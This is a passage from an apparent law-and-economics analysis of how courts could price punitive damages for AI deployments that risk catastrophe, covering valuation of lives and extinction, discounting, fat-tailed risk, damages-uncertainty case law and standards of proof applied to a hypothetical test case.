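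Jones's spending figures can't replace M in an award because they depend on how much precautions would reduce the risk. If no precaution could reduce it, the best amount to spend would be zero, but the people exposed would be in just as much danger. A court could use only his figure of $100,000 per person, which is the VSL multiplied by 1 percent and so doesn't independently support the $80 quadrillion.

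The price of a large risk also depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people. *The A.I. Dilemma* considers an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction. With logarithmic utility, under which extra money loses its value slowly, society should run the AI for 40 years, raising consumption 55-fold at a one in three risk of extinction. With the more cautious function in the table above, society should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk reaches 4 percent. Jones sets up both versions to match the same value of life today, so they give the same price for a small risk. The choice between them matters a great deal for whether to build such an AI, but much less for an award based on a 0.2 percent risk.

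If many developers created large risks, courts that priced each risk separately would charge more in total than society would pay to remove them all. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) give an example of two disasters, each certain to halve future consumption unless society prevents it. Preventing either one alone is worth 40 percent of consumption, but preventing both is worth only 60 percent, not 80, because each sacrifice makes the next more painful. The difference is slight for small risks.

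### People who do not yet exist

Every figure except Posner's leaves out future generations, and including them can raise M without limit. Jones adds only one future generation, as large as the present population. He values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of an average American, because that American is already about 40. This triples the value at stake, which would turn $80 quadrillion into $240 quadrillion. *The Black Hole Case* values a year of life at $129,000 and assumes that six billion people live on Earth until the Sun makes it uninhabitable in five billion years. The total is $3.87 septillion ($3.87 trillion trillion).

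The total depends mostly on how much less a court counts a benefit for each year it has to wait. If human life is worth B dollars a year, B grows at a rate g, and the court discounts future value at a rate r, then

M = B / (r − g)

as long as r is greater than g. At $129,000 per person, eight billion people give a B of about $1 quadrillion. With no growth, M is about $34 quadrillion at a 3 percent discount rate, $103 quadrillion at 1 percent and $1 quintillion (a thousand quadrillion) at 0.1 percent. If r is no greater than g, the sum never stops growing unless the court picks an end date.

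Economists commonly discount at 3 to 5 percent a year, which makes sense for money but is harder to defend for lives. In the lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), an Australian minister pointed out that a 5 percent rate makes Christopher Columbus's life worth more than the lives of all eight billion people alive today.

The case for counting future people rests on the total view, which holds that what matters is the total amount of well-being, whoever has it. On that view, extinction destroys the value of every worthwhile life that would have followed. The Australian Treasury lecture adds that future people can't vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue. If courts left them out, developers would have no reason to consider the largest group their risks affect.

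The opposing, person-affecting view holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. On this view, extinction would be terrible for people now alive but would not harm those who never come to exist. This view fits tort law better, since a lawsuit needs a plaintiff whom the defendant has injured. A jury would also have no evidence of how many people will live in the next billion years, or whether their lives will be good.

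For an award, the practical objection seems decisive. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the distant future. They also think the public could accept a policy on that basis. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) gives an example of each approach. At $50,000 for every present and future life, extinction costs $150 quintillion, which would justify spending up to $750 trillion a year on asteroid defence, more than nine times the world economy. Jason Matheny's 2007 analysis used standard life valuations and assumed that humanity might die out within a generation anyway, but it still supported spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year.

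### Disasters short of extinction

Lost output gives a firmer figure for disasters that people survive, because governments measure output and have records of past slumps. If a disaster permanently reduces output by a fraction f, its present cost is

M = f × GDP / r.

Posner used this approach for abrupt climate change, assuming a permanent 20 percent loss of output and a 3 percent discount rate, and got $67 trillion for the United States alone. The result still depends on how long the damage lasts. If output recovered fully after ten years, the same calculation would give about $17 trillion.

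Lost output is a poor measure of disasters that mainly kill people. Martin and Pindyck note that the 1918–1919 influenza pandemic killed 4 to 5 percent of the population of Europe and the United States but had little effect on GDP. Covid-19 cost the United States roughly $1 trillion in output, while its 1.3 million American deaths come to $13 trillion if each is valued at $10 million. At the same value, the more than seven million deaths worldwide come to over $70 trillion. An AI system that helped someone start a pandemic of that size would therefore do about 70 times the damage that Weil assumed.

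A court could add lost output to the value of the lives, provided it didn't count the same loss twice. The value of a statistical life (VSL) already includes the consumption the dead would have enjoyed, so the figure for lost output should include only the survivors' losses.

### When the expected loss has no limit

N is a sum over many possible catastrophes, and it can be infinite. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, shows that uncertainty about how a system works can give a probability distribution fat tails, even after people have learned from the evidence. This means the chance of a disaster falls slowly as its size increases. Standard utility functions also treat losses near zero consumption as enormous. One such function, −1/c, is −1 at normal consumption, −100 at a hundredth of it and −10,000 at a ten-thousandth. If the badness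 of an outcome grows faster than its probability shrinks, the expected loss is infinite unless something caps it, a result economists call the dismal theorem.

To see the same problem in dollars, suppose the system in the test case has a 0.2 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and smaller chances of causing disasters 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 times as large. N depends on how fast the chance falls as the disasters get larger.

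| With each tenfold increase in damage, the chance falls | N, stopping at $10 quadrillion | N with no cap |
|---|---|---|
| To a twentieth | $3.9 billion | $4 billion |
| To a tenth | $10 billion | Infinite |
| To a half | $1.56 trillion | Infinite |

In the last row, 80 percent of the capped total comes from the largest disaster, so the choice of cap nearly determines the award. No one has data on how quickly the probability of an AI disaster falls as its size increases.

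The main reply came from William Nordhaus, an economist known for his models of climate policy. He argued that Weitzman's theorem holds only under special assumptions, namely that the tails are fat enough and that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Together these imply that people would give up almost everything to remove even a minute chance of ruin, and people don't behave that way.

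Spending on asteroids supports him, because it shows that people don't treat the loss as infinite. In the early 2000s governments spent about $4 million a year on the danger, according to figures in Parson. Given a 1 in 250,000 annual chance of 1.5 billion deaths, that spending implies a loss of only $1 trillion, or less than $700 per life. That figure probably reflects neglect more than anyone's considered values, so it would be a bad basis for an award.

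A court needs a cap on the loss. *The Black Hole Case* points out that if the loss is infinite, a probability of one in a trillion gives an infinite price, while a probability of zero gives a price of zero. A physicist who called the danger insignificant could have meant either probability. The value of all present lives is the most natural cap, because it treats everyone's death as the worst possible outcome.

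### The effect on the award

The table below applies each figure to the test case's middle probability estimate, 0.2 percent. Each row assumes that the disaster it describes has this probability.

| Disaster and method | M | Total award |
|---|---|---|
| Weil's average uninsurable catastrophe | $1 trillion | $2 billion |
| Permanent 20% loss of US output, Posner's figure | $67 trillion | $134 billion |
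| Seven million deaths at $10 million each | $70 trillion | $140 billion |
| Extinction, Posner's figure | $600 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| Extinction, with the VSL proportional to income | $13 quadrillion | $27 trillion |
| Extinction, at $10 million per life | $80 quadrillion | $160 trillion |
| The same, with one future generation | $240 quadrillion | $480 trillion |
| Extinction, with five billion years of future lives | $3.87 septillion | $7.7 sextillion |

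Even the award in the second row is far more than most developers could pay. But a system with a 0.2 percent chance of causing some uninsurable catastrophe would presumably have a much smaller chance of causing extinction, so the lower rows overstate the award unless the court reduces p to match.

The award depends heavily on the size of that reduction. At $80 quadrillion for extinction, Weil's average of $1 trillion is possible only if fewer than 1 in 80,000 of the system's uninsurable catastrophes would kill everyone. With p at 0.2 percent, the whole deployment would then have less than a 1 in 40 million chance of causing extinction. If the share were 1 in 100 and p stayed the same, the average harm would be at least $800 trillion and the award at least $1.6 trillion. An expert who testified only about the chance of an uninsurable catastrophe would leave the jury to guess what share of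 those catastrophes would kill everyone.

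## Using the best estimate and putting the doubt on the wrongdoer

A court can accept that p and M are very uncertain and still name a figure. On this view, the jury hears the experts, settles on the estimates of p and M it finds most believable, and multiplies them. If the result is too high, the developer bears the error because it took the risk. American courts have long treated uncertain damages this way, though for losses that someone actually suffered.

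### The fact of damage and its amount

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Story Parchment Company v. Paterson Parchment Paper Company* (1931). Three companies dominated the American trade in vegetable parchment, a kind of paper. When Story Parchment entered the market, they conspired to cut prices, eventually below the cost of production, and Story had to close. A jury awarded it $65,000, which the trial judge tripled under antitrust law. The appeals court threw out the entire award, reasoning that prices might have fallen and Story might have failed without any conspiracy.

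The Supreme Court reinstated the verdict. It held that a plaintiff must prove the *fact* of damage, but that the jury may reach the *amount* by "just and reasonable inference", even if the result is only approximate. The evidence on the amount was thin. Story's plant had cost $235,000, and its treasurer, who was not an expert and had an interest in the outcome, thought it was worth $75,000 after the closure, a loss of $160,000 and more than twice the verdict. But the plant had obviously lost some value, and the justices let the jury decide how far to trust the treasurer.

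If plaintiffs had to prove an exact sum, a defendant who caused damage that was hard to measure would pay nothing. The justices quoted a Michigan court's remark that such a rule would produce certainty, but only "the certainty of injustice". They concluded that the wrongdoer should bear the risk of error.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Bigelow v. RKO Radio Pictures* (1946), the loss was harder to reconstruct. The owners of a Chicago cinema sued film distributors and rival cinemas that had conspired to keep new films from their cinema until the rivals had shown them. They offered two measures of the loss. A comparable cinema that received films a week earlier had taken in about $116,000 more over five years, and their own receipts had fallen by about $126,000 from an earlier period. The jury awarded $120,000, which the judge again tripled.

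The defendants objected that nobody could know what the cinema would have earned without the conspiracy. The Court replied that their own conspiracy had caused that uncertainty. It said that a jury may not guess, but may make a reasonable estimate from relevant data, and that the wrongdoer bears whatever uncertainty the wrong created. Under any other rule, victims of worse wrongs would be less likely to recover anything.

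### The rule in 2026

Courts still apply this rule, and to much larger sums. *In re Cathode Ray Tube (CRT) Antitrust Litigation* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, concerns a cartel that raised the price of the tubes in old televisions and computer monitors. The court entered a default against the last defendant, Irico, for serious misconduct over evidence. This settled Irico's liability but not the amount it owed.

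The expert for the indirect purchasers, who had bought the tubes through other companies, estimated their damages at $2.7 billion. Irico's expert modified the same statistical model and got $331 million. The court instead modified a model that another expert had built for the direct purchasers and applied it to both groups, because it made no sense to find that one cartel had raised the same prices by two different amounts. A court in a near-miss case could get the same consistency by taking p and M from the same witness.

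Courts also accept estimates of sales that a company never had the chance to make. In February 2026 a federal appeals court upheld $28.3 million in damages, tripled to $84.9 million, against a patent holder that had forced its licensees to buy its carbon filters too. The estimate assumed that the excluded competitor would have won half the market (Lourie 2026, *Ingevity Corporation v. BASF Corporation*). The defendant argued that this was speculative because the competitor had no earlier sales and its product was not certified, but the trial court disagreed.

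### The case for a best estimate of p

The argument in *Bigelow* about worse wrongs applies even more strongly to AI catastrophes, because no court would be left to measure the harm after human extinction. If courts also refuse to award damages for the risk beforehand because p is too uncertain, a developer that risks extinction pays nothing for the most dangerous part of its conduct and benefits from having taken a risk too new to measure.

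Weil would let a jury choose any figure for p within the range of reasonable estimates, which resembles the lenient half of the rule in *Story Parchment*. He told AXRP that judges can overturn a jury's figure if they conclude that no reasonable jury could have reached it, but that juries otherwise have wide discretion. He doesn't expect juries to be accurate, and he thinks rough figures are good enough as long as they aren't biased in one direction.

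Weil also argues that the alternatives demand more knowledge. A regulator deciding how strict to be has to estimate the same risk, but earlier and with less information, before any system has failed. It also has to know which precautions work, whereas a developer facing liability can work that out for itself. An article in Lawfare describes a related "pacing problem", in which the technology may have moved on by the time regulators understand a system and make a rule. For example, a rule that required audits only for models above a fixed size would miss smaller models that had since become dangerous.

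A regulator can often act without settling on p, whereas a jury has to choose a value, and any error in that value changes what the developer pays. This makes the comparison less favourable to juries than it looks. Suppose a precaution costs $5 million and would halve the risk in the test case. Even at the lowest estimate of p, 0.002 percent, it would remove $10 million of expected harm, so a regulator could require it whichever expert was right. If the precaution cost $1 billion, the regulator would only need to know whether p was above 0.2 percent.

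Weil says juries know more than regulators because they have seen how the system failed. This also conflicts with his position in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that evaluators should not revise their estimates of p in light of the near miss, since the developer could not have known about it beforehand. In the interview he partly reconciled the two by saying that the failure can show what the developer should have known. The jury then still has an advantage, but only in what the failure reveals about warning signs before deployment.

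### A catastrophe that did not happen

The other half of the rule in *Story Parchment* favours the developer, because the lenient standard applies only once a plaintiff has proved that some damage occurred. The Court excluded losses that are "not the certain result of the wrong". In the clinical trial, the injuries count as damage, but the catastrophe does not because it never happened.

Justice Felix Frankfurter, dissenting in *Bigelow*, agreed that a wrongdoer should bear doubts about the amount of damages. But he thought the cinema had not proved that it would have earned more without the conspiracy, because each distributor could lawfully have favoured its own cinemas. He wrote that a wrong to the public does not by itself establish an injury to the person suing. The majority thought the evidence of injury was ample, but did not say that a plaintiff could win without it. Exposing people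 to a risk of extinction is a wrong to the public, and the hundred patients bore no more of that risk than anyone else.

Weil's supporters could reply that plaintiffs need to prove only the risk. Although the catastrophe did not happen, the developer exposed people to a chance of it, and N is the price of that chance. Some courts already treat a patient's lost chance of recovery as an injury. The plaintiffs would prove that the deployment created a risk of catastrophe, and the jury would then estimate how large that risk was.

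This fits the wording of the rule, but it makes the first step very easy to pass. It is easy to imagine a plant that has lost no value, but few people could show that an advanced AI system has no chance at all of causing a disaster. All five experts in the test case think there was some risk, so even the least worried expert's evidence would get the plaintiffs past the first step. The whole dispute would then be about the amount, where the standard is lenient. A court could instead require proof that p exceeded some minimum, such as 0.1 percent, but then whether there was any award at all would depend on which experts the court believed.

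The purpose of the rule is also different. The justices wanted to prevent injured people from going uncompensated, but the patients in the clinical trial already have their $10 million in compensation, with or without punitive damages. The defendants in both antitrust cases did face judgments for three times the estimated loss, so courts have let rough estimates determine sums well beyond compensation. But Congress had fixed the multiplier, and the jury still had to find an actual loss for the judge to multiply.

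A better reply is that near-miss awards replace compensatory damages that nobody could collect after a catastrophe. The developer would owe those damages if the disaster happened and the courts survived, so it makes sense to apply the rule that would have governed them. This justifies making the developer pay, but not giving each of the hundred patients $20 million for a disaster that threatened everyone.

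### Who is responsible for the doubt

In *Bigelow*, the wrongdoer bears the uncertainty that "his own wrong has created". The conspirators had prevented the open competition that would have shown what the cinema could earn. An AI developer has not similarly interfered with the evidence about p, since the forecasters in the 2022 tournament would have disagreed just as much if this developer had never existed.

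However, the developer chose to deploy its system while the science was in that state. Weil told AXRP that he wants a company that isn't confident in a system's safety to wait, perhaps six months, for better tools to examine what happens inside the system. If the company goes ahead anyway, it is responsible for acting in ignorance, even though it didn't cause that ignorance.

The developer also controls most of the evidence about its own system, including the training records, internal test results, reports of earlier incidents and the system itself, on which it can run new tests. Patients who took part in a clinical trial have none of this. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) reports that many tort scholars think AI decisions are so opaque that injured people will ordinarily be unable to prove negligence or a defect. This is a reason to require less proof from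 plaintiffs, but the opacity also limits what a developer can show about its own system.

How much of the doubt the developer could remove depends on what the experts disagree about. In the test case, the highest estimate is 2,500 times the lowest. Suppose the experts differ by a factor of 50 on what this system was able and inclined to do, and by another factor of 50 on whether people would have stopped it in time. If the developer's records settled the first issue completely, the awards would still differ by a factor of 50, ranging from about $280 million to $14 billion with $2 billion in the middle.

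The real split may be less favourable. The organizers of the 2023 project expected that even an independent finding of dangerous abilities would only slightly narrow the gap between sceptics and concerned experts. Tests of one system should give a court better evidence about that system than about AI in general, but no developer has records that would settle a disagreement about how the world works.

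### Chiang's dilemma

Tun-Jen Chiang, a law professor at George Mason University, thinks that every way courts can handle poor evidence about the amount of a loss has drawbacks. *The Information-Forcing Dilemma in Damages Law* (Chiang 2017) gives the example of a defendant who negligently destroys the Mona Lisa. The Louvre has clearly lost something but can't prove exactly how much.

A strict court awards nothing, which gives future plaintiffs a strong reason to bring good evidence but is plainly wrong in the case at hand. In the 1880s the Supreme Court awarded a carpet company six cents because the company could not prove how much an infringement had cost it. Coleman's *Left With Nothing but an Injunction* describes a more recent example, from January 2026. The jury had found that the defendants stole trade secrets, but an appeals court upheld the loss of the $75 million verdict because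 the plaintiff had failed to apportion its damages.

A forgiving court makes its best guess, which is fairer in the individual case but weakens the incentive to gather evidence. If the true loss is $50 million, the court may guess $10 million in one case and $90 million in another, but it will be right on average. A plaintiff who doesn't mind risk can expect $50 million with or without evidence, and saves money by not collecting any. Chiang concedes that more cautious plaintiffs would still gather some. He regards the distinction between fact and amount as a version of this forgiving approach, because a court that won't award zero can do little but award its best guess.

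Judges who dislike the results sometimes avoid the rule. In a 1983 case, MCI had won $600 million, before tripling, from AT&T for shutting it out of the telephone market. The appeals court agreed that AT&T had broken the law but ordered a new trial on damages, because MCI had not separated the losses caused by AT&T's unlawful acts from those caused by fair competition. The court called this a failure to prove causation, but Chiang argues that it was a question of amount, on which *Story Parchment* did not require such precision.

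Making the defendant prove the amount moves the difficulty of proof without removing it. In American copyright law, the plaintiff must prove the infringer's revenue, and the infringer must prove which part of it came from something else. When Timex used another company's material in advertisements for a line of watches, the material's owner claimed a share of the profits from every watch in the line. The court rejected the claim, noting that on the owner's reasoning, someone suing General Mills could present the company's $11.5 billion in revenue and leave the company to prove which part was unrelated. It required the owner to link the profits to the infringement, which put the burden back on the plaintiff.

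In the test case, requiring strict proof would rule out punitive damages, even though all five experts believe there was a risk. Under a best-guess rule, the patients' lawyers would have little reason to pay for tests of the system if they expected the tests to leave the average award unchanged. If the developer had to prove p or pay the highest award, a company that had created a 0.2 percent risk but couldn't prove it would pay $50 billion, 25 times the correct award of $2 billion. A judge who relented and awarded $2 billion would show later developers that courts don't enforce the rule.

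### Who can find out more cheaply

Chiang proposes that courts demand evidence only when it is worth more to society than it costs, and demand it from whichever side can produce it more cheaply. At the end of a trial, the judge would ask whether either side had neglected to produce evidence that was worth producing. The judge would lower the award if the plaintiff had, and raise it if the defendant had. If both had, the judge would penalize the more negligent side. Chiang doesn't expect judges to calculate these costs and benefits exactly, just as they don't when deciding whether a driver took reasonable care.

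One objection is that each side can already demand the other's documents before trial. Chiang answers that having the documents is different from understanding them. A defendant knows which documents matter, can explain why they conflict, can create new ones and knows which employees to ask. AI developers especially have this advantage, because their engineers could design a revealing test far more easily than a patient's lawyer could.

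Under this rule, the developer would have to produce evidence about what its system could do, how it behaved in testing and what staff had warned about. Neither side could easily produce better evidence on whether society would contain a dangerous AI system, so the court would use its best estimate on that point and penalize neither side for the lack of evidence. This seems the most defensible way to extend *Bigelow* to near misses, because it penalizes the developer only for doubt the developer could have removed.

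Setting the penalty is harder. Chiang suggests making it slightly larger than what the party saved by withholding the evidence, then increasing it to account for the chance of not being caught. If a developer saved $5 million by skipping tests and had a one in four chance of being caught, the court would add a little over $20 million to the award. If it instead hid tests that would have raised the jury's estimate from 0.2 to 1 percent, it would have saved $8 billion, and the court would have to add more than $32 billion at the same odds. Few developers could pay that, so the remedy works better against developers that carelessly skip tests than against those that hide them.

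Courts may also be unwilling to go that far. In the cathode ray tube case, Irico lost every defence on liability because of its misconduct, but the court still weighed the experts' models against each other rather than simply adopting the highest estimate.

### The range in the test case

Even if the developer produced everything it had, a jury following Weil's standard would still have to choose a figure from the range that reasonable people could reach. That range is far wider in the test case than in the cases the lenient rule comes from.

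| Case | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bigelow* | $116,000 | $126,000 | 1.1 |
| Cathode ray tubes, indirect purchasers | $331 million | $2.7 billion | 8 |
| Test case | $20 million | $50 billion | 2,500 |

The Chicago cinema's two measures used different data and nearly agreed. The experts on cathode ray tubes disagreed much more, but they were analysing records of real prices, and the court could examine whether a model should account for shipping costs or the launch of Windows 95. The experts in the test case have no record of catastrophes to analyse, so a jury would have much less evidence for choosing between them.

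The five experts are equally credible, so a reasonable person could have reached any of their estimates. A jury could therefore award $20 million, $50 billion or anything in between, and the judge would have no grounds to overturn the award. Crouch (2026) reports that a federal appeals court recently drew a similar line in a patent case, telling judges to exclude experts who contradict a critical fact but to let the jury decide any dispute on which reasonable minds can differ.

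Weil's standard doesn't require juries to average the estimates. Two juries could hear the same testimony about the same system, one could award twice the compensatory damages and the other 5,000 times as much, and both awards would stand. A legislature could narrow that range by telling juries which average to use.

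## Awarding only what is proved

A legislature could instruct juries to charge the developer only for risk that the plaintiffs have proved. The jury would find the highest value that it was confident p reached or exceeded, and the developer would pay for that much risk. This would prevent the largest awards in the test case but leave most of the expected harm unpaid for.

The argument for this approach starts from how punishment differs from compensation. Overcompensating a plaintiff costs the defendant money, while punishing a defendant by mistake also marks them as a serious wrongdoer. Lazer and Higgitt (2009), in *Ascertaining the Burden of Proof for an Award for Punitive Damages*, think this stigma may be the best reason to demand stronger proof, because punitive damages involve allegations of exceptional misconduct and can ruin a reputation.

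### The standard in each state

In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff must prove a claim by a preponderance of the evidence. Shearer (2003), in *Punitive Damage Awards, Caps, and Standards*, defines this as more likely than not, generally 50.1 percent. For punitive damages, most states require clear and convincing evidence, which Shearer describes as showing a high probability or reasonable certainty. Colorado requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial.

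The table combines Lazer and Higgitt's list with entries for Michigan, Missouri and Vermont from *Punitive Damages in Medical Malpractice Actions* by Cohen and Rainson (2006). Some states may have changed their rules since then. Lazer and Higgitt found no Illinois authority on the question.

| Standard for punitive damages | States |
|---|---|
| Clear and convincing evidence | Alabama, Alaska, Arizona, Arkansas, California, Florida, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Indiana, Iowa, Kansas, Kentucky, Maine, Maryland, Minnesota, Mississippi, Missouri, Montana, Nevada, New Jersey, North Carolina, North Dakota, Ohio, Oklahoma, Oregon, South Carolina, South Dakota, Tennessee, Texas, Utah, Virginia, Wisconsin |
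| Preponderance of the evidence | Connecticut, Delaware, Louisiana, Massachusetts, Michigan, New Mexico, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, West Virginia, Wyoming |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Colorado |
| Appeals courts disagree | New York |
| Generally no punitive damages | Nebraska, New Hampshire, Washington |

A legislature that adopted near-miss awards could choose either civil standard of proof, because the U.S. Supreme Court has held that the Constitution requires no more than a preponderance of the evidence. Sonia Sotomayor, then a trial judge in New York, argued for that lower standard. She reasoned that punitive damages are not a separate claim, so it makes more sense to apply the same standard to them as to the rest of the lawsuit.

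### Whether the standard covers the amount

A plaintiff has to establish both that the defendant deserves punishment and how large the punishment should be, and Florida sets a different standard of proof for each. Under Florida Statutes' *Punitive damages; burden of proof* (2011), the plaintiff must prove entitlement by clear and convincing evidence, but the amount only by the greater weight of the evidence, which is the ordinary standard.

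Hawaii's Supreme Court reached a similar position in *Guieb v. Guieb* (Eddins, 2025), a dispute between two brothers who owned muffler shops together. One had taken over the most profitable shop for his own company, and the court held that a jury should have decided whether to award punitive damages against him. The court adopted section 39 of a draft Restatement, the American Law Institute's summary of tort law for guiding courts. Under section 39, the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant intended harm, recklessly disregarded a substantial risk of harm to the plaintiff "or others", or otherwise acted outrageously or maliciously. The jury then has discretion over the award, and section 39 sets no standard of proof for its size.

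Elsewhere, the wording could apply the standard of proof to the amount as well. South Carolina Legislature's *Verdicts* requires a plaintiff who claims punitive damages to prove "such damages" by clear and convincing evidence. The model jury instruction in Ninth Circuit's *Punitive Damages*, for federal courts in the western states, more explicitly requires the plaintiff to prove, by whichever standard applies, that the jury should award punitive damages "and, if so, the amount". A judge who gave that instruction with the clear and convincing standard would be telling jurors to apply that standard to the size of the award.

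The Supreme Court has cast doubt on whether anyone can prove such an amount. In *Cooper Industries, Inc. v. Leatherman Tool Group, Inc.* (2001), a jury awarded Leatherman $50,000 in compensation and $4.5 million in punitive damages against a company that had advertised its new pocket tool with photographs of a modified Leatherman tool. The justices sent the case back for the appeals court to decide, without deferring to the trial judge, whether the award was unconstitutionally large. As Litwiller quotes in *A Critical Re-Examination of the American Jury*, they reasoned that actual damages are a question of "historical or predictive fact", but the level of punitive damages "is not really a 'fact' 'tried' by the jury". If so, no standard of proof can apply to the amount once the jury has decided to punish.

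That reasoning fits a near-miss award badly. A jury that fines a cheat $4.5 million is deciding what the cheating deserves, whereas the near-miss formula requires estimates of how likely a catastrophe was (p) and how much damage it would have done. Those look much more like questions of predictive fact. If amounts are exempt from the higher standard because they are not facts, p should have to meet it.

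*Leatherman* would also limit a jury's freedom to pick any reasonable estimate, because appellate judges would decide for themselves whether the award was grossly excessive. An award of $50 billion for $10 million of injuries would not survive merely because a credible expert had supported it. The Constitution forbids jurors to punish a defendant for harm to people outside the lawsuit, although they may treat a risk to those people as evidence of how bad the conduct was. Supporters of near-miss awards would have to persuade judges that charging for a risk to everyone is different from punishing harm to everyone.

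### Proving that the developer was reckless

Even if the higher standard applies only to entitlement, the jury may have to consider p before it sets the amount. Under the definition Hawaii adopted, a reckless person knows of a risk, or knows facts that make it obvious, and fails to take a precaution whose burden is slight compared with the risk. The size of the risk is therefore part of what the plaintiff must prove.

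The $5 million precaution in the test case would have halved the risk. Four of the five experts' estimates imply that it would have prevented at least $100 million of expected harm, or 20 times its cost. If the developer knew about the danger, the plaintiffs could plausibly prove recklessness with that evidence without settling on a value for p. If the precaution had cost $1 billion, the middle estimate would imply a benefit of exactly $1 billion, and only the highest would make the cost look small by comparison.

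Weil wants punitive damages to apply even to developers who were not reckless. Hawaii's courts allow them under strict liability if the defendant behaved outrageously. But a developer that took every reasonable precaution would rarely meet that condition, so the legislature would have to drop the requirement of bad conduct. The clear and convincing evidence standard would then protect the developer only if it applied to the amount of the award.

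### Confidence in a probability

To apply the standard to p, a jury has to combine two probabilities: the chance that the deployment would cause a catastrophe, and the jury's confidence about how large that chance was. The first is like the share of red balls in a bag of 10,000, which is a fact. The second is like the confidence of someone who has drawn a sample and might be 80 percent sure that at least two of the 10,000 are red.

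The five experts in the test case are equally credible, so the jury can give each a one-in-five chance of being right. It can then calculate how confident it should be that p is at least as high as each estimate.

| Value of p | Confidence that p is at least this high | Total award |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | 100% | $20 million |
| 0.02% | 80% | $200 million |
| 0.2% | 60% | $2 billion |
| 1% | 40% | $10 billion |
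| 5% | 20% | $50 billion |

The award is the largest in the table whose confidence level meets the standard of proof. Under a preponderance standard, it is $2 billion, the same as the median. If clear and convincing evidence means about 75 percent confidence, the award falls to $200 million. If the standard is beyond a reasonable doubt, at 90 or 95 percent, the award is $20 million.

Courts express the standard in words, and 75 percent is only one reading of it. A jury that took the standard to mean 60 percent would award $2 billion, and one that took it to mean 85 percent would award $20 million. The awards differ so much because the jury has only five estimates to choose from.

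With a continuous range of estimates, the jumps disappear, but another problem becomes visible. Suppose the jury's best guess is 0.2 percent and its typical error is a factor of 10 in either direction, following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. It can then be 75 percent confident that p is at least 0.042 percent, so the award is about $420 million. If its typical error is a factor of 100, the award falls to about $90 million. The best guess is the same in both cases, but the developer pays about $330 million less when the risk is harder to measure, which gives it a reason not to investigate.

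The jury also has to know whether to apply the standard to p and M separately or to their product. If each number has a typical error of a factor of 10 and the errors are independent, the jury can be 75 percent confident that the product is at least $220 million. If it instead finds a minimum for each number with 75 percent confidence and multiplies the two minimums, it gets only $90 million, because this allows for both estimates being too high at once. Applying the standard to the product is better, since the developer pays for the product.

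A more basic objection is that an AI deployment happens only once, so no one can find p by counting catastrophes, as one could by counting the balls in a bag. On another view of probability, p is how strongly the evidence supports expecting a catastrophe, so it already includes any doubt about which expert is right. p is then the mean, 1.24 percent. Weil's definition is closer to this view, because he asks what a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated.

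If the court accepts that view, the higher standard can apply only to whether the evidence is sound. The jury would have to be clearly convinced that the experts had tested the right system and reported the results honestly, but not that p exceeded any particular value. Evidence that met this standard would support the full mean award of $12.4 billion, 62 times the $200 million allowed under the other reading. The mean is the better measure of expected harm, but it gives the developer none of the protection a higher standard is supposed to provide, because one worried witness's estimate still accounts for four fifths of the award.

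### Whether jurors apply the standard

All these calculations assume that jurors treat the standards differently. Horvitz & Levy's *Does the "clear and convincing evidence" standard of proof for punitive damages make any difference?* (2012) reports an experiment that suggests they don't. Mock jurors read summaries of two personal injury trials and decided whether the defendants were liable for punitive damages. The researchers gave each juror one of the three standards, stated in words or as a number. Jurors given the beyond a reasonable doubt standard were just as likely to find against the defendant as those given the preponderance standard, and stating the standard as a number made almost no difference.

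The researchers suggest that people avoid effortful reasoning when the material is complicated or ambiguous, as testimony about AI catastrophes would be. But the experiment tested individuals, and a group that argued over the instruction might take it more seriously. The experiment also covered only the decision to punish, not the amount.

A court could reduce the problem by having the judge rather than the jurors apply the threshold. On the verdict form, jurors could state how confident they were that p was at least 0.02 percent, at least 0.2 percent and so on, and the judge could use their answers to find the award that met the standard. Jurors might still misjudge their confidence, but they could no longer ignore the difference between 51 and 75 percent.

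### Which experts the jury hears

Judges can also insist on proof by deciding which experts may testify. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side that calls an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and a reliable method, reliably applied. Allen, Brain and Lacerda (2025) note in *Reference Guide on Estimation of Economic Damages* that attempts to exclude damages experts have become relatively common. One ground is that the expert is qualified in general but not on the matter in dispute. For example, a machine learning researcher might be qualified to explain what a system can do but not how governments would respond to an attack.

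Two patent decisions from 2025 show how strict judges can be about numbers. In the first, a jury had ordered Google to pay about $20 million because its Nest thermostats infringed a patent. The appeals court ordered a new trial on damages in *EcoFactor, Inc. v. Google LLC* (Moore, 2025) because the licences did not support the testimony of EcoFactor's expert. He had said that earlier licensees agreed to a particular royalty per thermostat, but two of the licences he relied on gave that rate only as EcoFactor's own belief, and one of those stated that the payment was not based on sales.

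The court accepted that the same facts can support a range of reasonable royalties, and that opposing experts may give contradictory figures. But a partial dissent, which Mondaq's *Gatekeeping Reasserted* quotes, objected that the majority had treated disputed facts as if they were insufficient ones.

In a near-miss case, a witness might testify that AI researchers put the risk from this system at 0.2 percent, but cite a survey about AI in general. That would be much like the mistake in *EcoFactor*, because the survey would not show what the researchers believed about this system.

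The second decision concerned a patent on surgical staplers. Rex Medical's expert estimated that Intuitive Surgical would have paid $20 million to license it, based on a $10 million licence that another company had bought. That licence covered the disputed patent and 35 other patents and applications, and the expert never worked out what the disputed patent alone was worth. The judge excluded his analysis of the licence days before the trial. The jury still awarded $10 million, and the judge reduced the award to $1.

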